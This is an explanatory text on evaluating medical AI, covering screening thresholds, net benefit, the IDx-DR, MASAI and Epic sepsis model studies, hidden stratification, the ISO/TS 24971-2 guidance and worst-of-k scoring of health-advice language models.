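The cautious setting finds seven more cases and adds 1,980 false alarms, or about 283 per extra case. That ratio depends on prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. The same change would add about 26 false alarms per extra case if 1,000 of the 10,000 people were ill, and more than 2,800 if ten were. A setting that suits a specialist clinic can therefore be a poor choice for screening the general public.

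The choice of setting also depends on how many people specialists can see. Suppose they can see only 1,500. At the standard setting, 1,080 people have an alarm, so specialists can see them all and diagnose 90 cases. At the cautious setting, which is more sensitive, 3,067 people have an alarm. Specialists can see fewer than half of them and, if they pick them at random, diagnose about 47 cases. The cautious setting then leaves more cases undiagnosed.

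The choice also depends on the disease. A false alarm may mean an extra eye examination or a biopsy. A slow-moving disease that the software misses this year may still be treatable at next year's screening, but sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, can kill within days.

Net benefit puts these considerations into one figure. If *w* is the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of finding a case:

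net benefit = (cases found − *w* × false alarms) / people screened

Researchers usually get *w* by asking for the lowest risk of disease that would justify a follow-up. If the answer is *t*, then *w* = *t* / (1 − *t*). The braking threshold for a car comes from weighing harms in the same way. The table shows the net benefit per 10,000 people, measured in found cases, for different judgments of how many false alarms cancel out one found case.

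| False alarms that cancel out one found case | Screen nobody | Standard setting | Cautious setting | Refer everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −108 | −497 | −1,880 |
| 100 | 0 | 80.1 | 67.3 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 0 | 88.0 | 91.1 | 80.2 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 89.8 | 96.4 | 98.0 |

The standard setting is best if one found case is worth between 11 and 283 false alarms, and the cautious setting is best between 283 and 2,310. Above 2,310, it is best to refer everyone without using the software. The method's main attraction is that people who disagree about the exact number may still agree on the setting. But the method counts every found case as equally valuable, so a setting that finds many mild cases can score higher than one that finds a few dangerous ones.

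### The first autonomous diabetic-eye system

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. IDx-DR, which looks for this damage in photographs, was the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The system's maker funded the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and withheld the results from the maker until the end.

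Staff with four hours of training took the photographs. Certified photographers then took a second, wider set, which three expert readers graded to provide the correct answers. The researchers had fixed the criteria in advance:

| | Minimum the trial had to rule out | Value the trial was planned around | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
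| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

The system passed on both measures. Abràmoff and colleagues also write that its sensitivity exceeded 85%. The measured value did, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial showed that the true sensitivity is above 75% but not that it is above 85%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory data set. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the trial's tougher reference standard, less experienced photographers and less selective choice of patients.

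A minimum sensitivity of 75% looks more reasonable when compared with existing care, although it may seem low for what the researchers call a patient safety criterion, particularly as the minimum for specificity was higher. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, and in three earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining the retina directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale.

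The severity of the missed cases also matters. The system missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. Only one of them was among the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to their vision, so it missed about 3% of the dangerous cases and 15% of the others. But photographs don't show every threat to vision. A scan that measures retinal thickness found 19 people with swelling at the centre of the retina, and the expert readers had recognised only six of them from photographs. The system flagged 16 of the 19, usually because it had detected something else wrong with the eye or had picked up signs the readers missed.

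The system gave no result for 33 of 852 people (3.9%) because their images were too poor. Ten of the 33 had the disease. If a clinic sends all 33 to an eye doctor, 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88%) get referred, but the other 23 people without a result make an unnecessary visit. If the clinic sends all 33 home, only 83% of people with the disease get referred. Keeping the share without a result this low required more than one attempt for about a third of participants and drops to widen the pupils for nearly a quarter. A busy clinic that skips the drops will have more patients without a result.

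Those patients may not be a random selection. Black participants made up 28% of the people whose results the researchers could analyse, but 47% of the 73 whose results they could not. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, although by a simple comparison of the two shares, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 1,000 trials. The gap is weak evidence about the software, since 40 of the 73 lacked an expert grading and the rest may have come mostly from one or two clinics.

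The developers also chose to have the system detect only one disease. Eleven participants had enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got the result "not detected". The result was correct for diabetic damage, but a patient could easily take it as an all-clear for the whole eye. The FDA authorised the system only for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. This restriction serves the same purpose as a car's operational design domain.

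*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a later version that works with a cheaper handheld camera and one image per eye. More clinics can afford the camera, but each image has less contrast and the system examines less of the retina.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms need both of them. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped them spot suspicious areas. If it scored a cancer too low, one radiologist still read the mammogram, but a second did not.

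The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. Screening failed to catch these cancers in time. The researchers decided beforehand that they would accept the new method if it raised this rate by less than 20% compared with the existing system, allowing somewhat worse results in return for less work.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the outcome for nearly 106,000 women:

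| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The method passed because 1.18 is just below the limit of 1.20. The trial doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, since the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of almost a fifth.

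The gain in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading for radiologists. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it rises with every extra cancer found there, including any that would never have harmed the woman. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 with AI, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

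Per 1,000 women, AI support found 1.4 more cancers at screening but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers, or 0.6 at the most favourable end of the 95% interval. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found after the trial's follow-up ended, or never. The expert panel argues that finding them is a real benefit because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is plausible, since screening is meant to find such cancers. The next screening round would provide stronger evidence. If the software found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in that round among the women who had AI-supported screening.

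The researchers also checked for harm during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. The analysis found no sign that AI support was lowering detection, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive.

Updating the software raises the question of coverage again. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share went from 45.0% to 44.5%. The update improved the software on cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not on the ones they had missed.

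### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic patient records, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much about how well it worked. At one hospital system, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but still missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. A review by researchers at Northwell Health, reported by TechTarget, found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the model, on a scale where 0.5 is random ranking and 1 is perfect.

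Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It did better than the original at every site and on every measure. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases:

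| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that hospitals can't safely copy each other's. Michigan would find fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have many more false alarms with Michigan's 14. Prevalence matters as much as in the screening example. The model ranks patients best at MetroHealth, but a flagged patient is more likely to have sepsis in Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common.

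The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a blood count wasn't available yet, and excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. The excluded patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model detected about 54% of cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Doctors may well have recognised many of these patients on arrival, but the model didn't help identify them.

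The burden on staff depends on how one counts alerts. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. They recommend silencing repeat alerts and having each hospital test the model on its own patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version as of August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

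A model's measured performance also depends on how a case is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the sepsis model silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. The definitions yielded between 2,366 and 5,832 cases in 198,494 visits, and AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A developer who chose the definition after seeing these results could present the same model as good or excellent.

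With the broadest definition and a threshold of 9, the model found 82% of cases, with about 7.7 false alarms for each true one. By the net benefit formula, that is better than having no model if the benefit of a true alarm outweighs the harm of 7.7 false ones, which seems likely for a disease this deadly. But a true alarm doesn't help if the doctor has already started treatment. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, which is often a sign that they suspect sepsis, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when the cut-off was the first blood culture or antibiotic order, and Wong and colleagues found only small drops in similar checks. The model therefore seems to provide some real warning, though neither study tested whether the warnings save lives.

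### When a good average hides a dangerous subtype

A label such as "cancer" or "sepsis" covers several kinds of case, and a model can do well on the label overall while failing on one kind. Researchers call this hidden stratification. Suppose 950 of 1,000 cancers grow slowly and 50 are aggressive. A model that finds 893 of the slow ones and 20 of the aggressive ones has a sensitivity of 91%, although it misses 60% of the cancers most urgent to treat. If every case is recorded only as "cancer", nobody can calculate the miss rate for aggressive cancers.

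Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung come from patients who already have a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who introduced the term hidden stratification, found that a model was much better at recognising collapsed lungs in these patients than in those without a drain, who may still need a diagnosis.

The sepsis data from Boston contain a milder version of the problem. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases. The overall figure is higher because about two-thirds of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department and very rarely had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below gravely ill patients. A doctor on a ward needs to know which admitted patients are developing sepsis, and 0.75 is the better guide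 to how well the model identifies them. The lower figure doesn't prove that the model treats admitted patients worse, because anyone would find it harder to rank a group in which everybody is fairly ill.

Developers who know about a subtype can test it separately, but rare subtypes provide too few cases for a precise estimate. In the diabetic-eye trial, the system flagged 16 of 19 people with central swelling, a sensitivity of 84% with a 95% interval from 60% to 97%. (The researchers didn't analyse why it flagged so many of them, so any explanation is an inference.) The system also found all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy, but a system that misses 17% of such cases would have a 5% chance of doing the same. A trial would need 59 cases without a miss to show that the system misses fewer than 5%. If such cases were as common as in this trial, that would mean analysing about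 3,000 people instead of 819, even though the researchers had already recruited extra high-risk patients.

Performance estimates can be meaningless for groups with very few cases. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions in the Boston data, only one patient had sepsis by one definition, and the model's AUROC was 0.04, far worse than guessing. By another definition, there was also one case, but the AUROC was 0.80. The 95% interval for the first figure is narrow, at 0.03 to 0.05, but it reflects only the variation among patients without sepsis, because a single case can't show how much the model's scores vary between septic patients.

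A developer can collect cases of the dangerous subtype from many hospitals but, as with staged floods, then needs separate data on how common the subtype is.

### Acceptance criteria and monitoring

In June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on managing the risks of medical devices that use machine learning. In the introduction, which Certifico's *ISO/TS 24971-2:2026* (2026) reproduces, ISO tells manufacturers to set a device's acceptance criteria at the start of development, because test results could influence criteria set at the end. The diabetic-eye trial followed this principle with its minimums of 75% and 77.5%. A hospital that picked its definition of sepsis after seeing the three AUROC values would break it.

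The guidance distinguishes these criteria from the criteria for acceptable risk. A device could reach its planned sensitivity and still pose an unacceptable risk, for instance if most of its misses are aggressive cancers. CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of the same document from the European standards committee, adds that manufacturers should judge a risk by its severity alone when nobody can estimate the probability of harm. That keeps them from dismissing a deadly subtype because they have too few cases to measure the miss rate. But equally severe harms then get the same rating, whether they are expected once a year or once a century.

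Manufacturers may also restrict the intended use of a device that performs worse for some groups of patients. Under the draft, the overall assessment should include silent failures, in which the device fails without alerting the user. If safety depends on monitoring after release, the manufacturer must plan which data to collect. If it depends on retraining, the plan should include the conditions that trigger an update.

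None of this determines how good a device has to be. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises the guidance for its list of hazards but notes that it rarely explains how much of a problem is too much or how to measure it. For example, the guidance mentions sample sizes for patient populations and thresholds for detecting a decline in performance, but doesn't go into detail on either. Manufacturers have to find these numbers elsewhere and justify them to a regulator.

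In the United States, that regulator is the FDA. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers report performance separately for relevant groups, such as patients of different ages, sexes and races, and for different sites and equipment. It also encourages them to plan how they will monitor a device in use. Such guidance isn't legally binding, and a reported subgroup may still be too small to support a conclusion. Monitoring can help, because a rare subtype that appears 16 times in a trial may appear hundreds of times in a year of use. But the hospital has to find out which patients really had the disease, and those the software cleared often have no further test.

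### Language models that give health advice

ISO/TS 24971-2 doesn't apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. Language models add a difficulty because they can give a good answer to a question and a dangerous one when asked again. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, measures this with a worst-of-*k* score. The test consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, for which physicians wrote criteria that add or deduct points. To calculate the worst-of-*k* score, testers have the model respond to each conversation *k* times, take the lowest score for each, and average these over all conversations.

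A model's worst-of-16 score falls below its average when its bad answers occur at random, but not when it always fails the same questions. For example, an invented model D scores 0.9 on 95% of its answers to any question and 0.1 on the other 5%, at random. A second invented model, E, always scores 0.9 on 95% of the questions and 0.1 on the other 5%, which might all concern one rare disease. Both average 0.86. With 16 answers per question, D has a 56% chance of giving at least one bad answer, so its worst-of-16 score is about 0.45. E's stays at 0.86 because it scores the same each time a question is repeated.

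The worst-of-*k* score therefore reveals unreliable answers but not hidden stratification. To find E's weakness, testers would need enough questions about the rare disease and would have to score them separately. The score can also miss very rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, 16 attempts will include one for only about 0.16% of questions, which barely changes the average. A service that answers a million such questions a day would still give about 100 dangerous answers.
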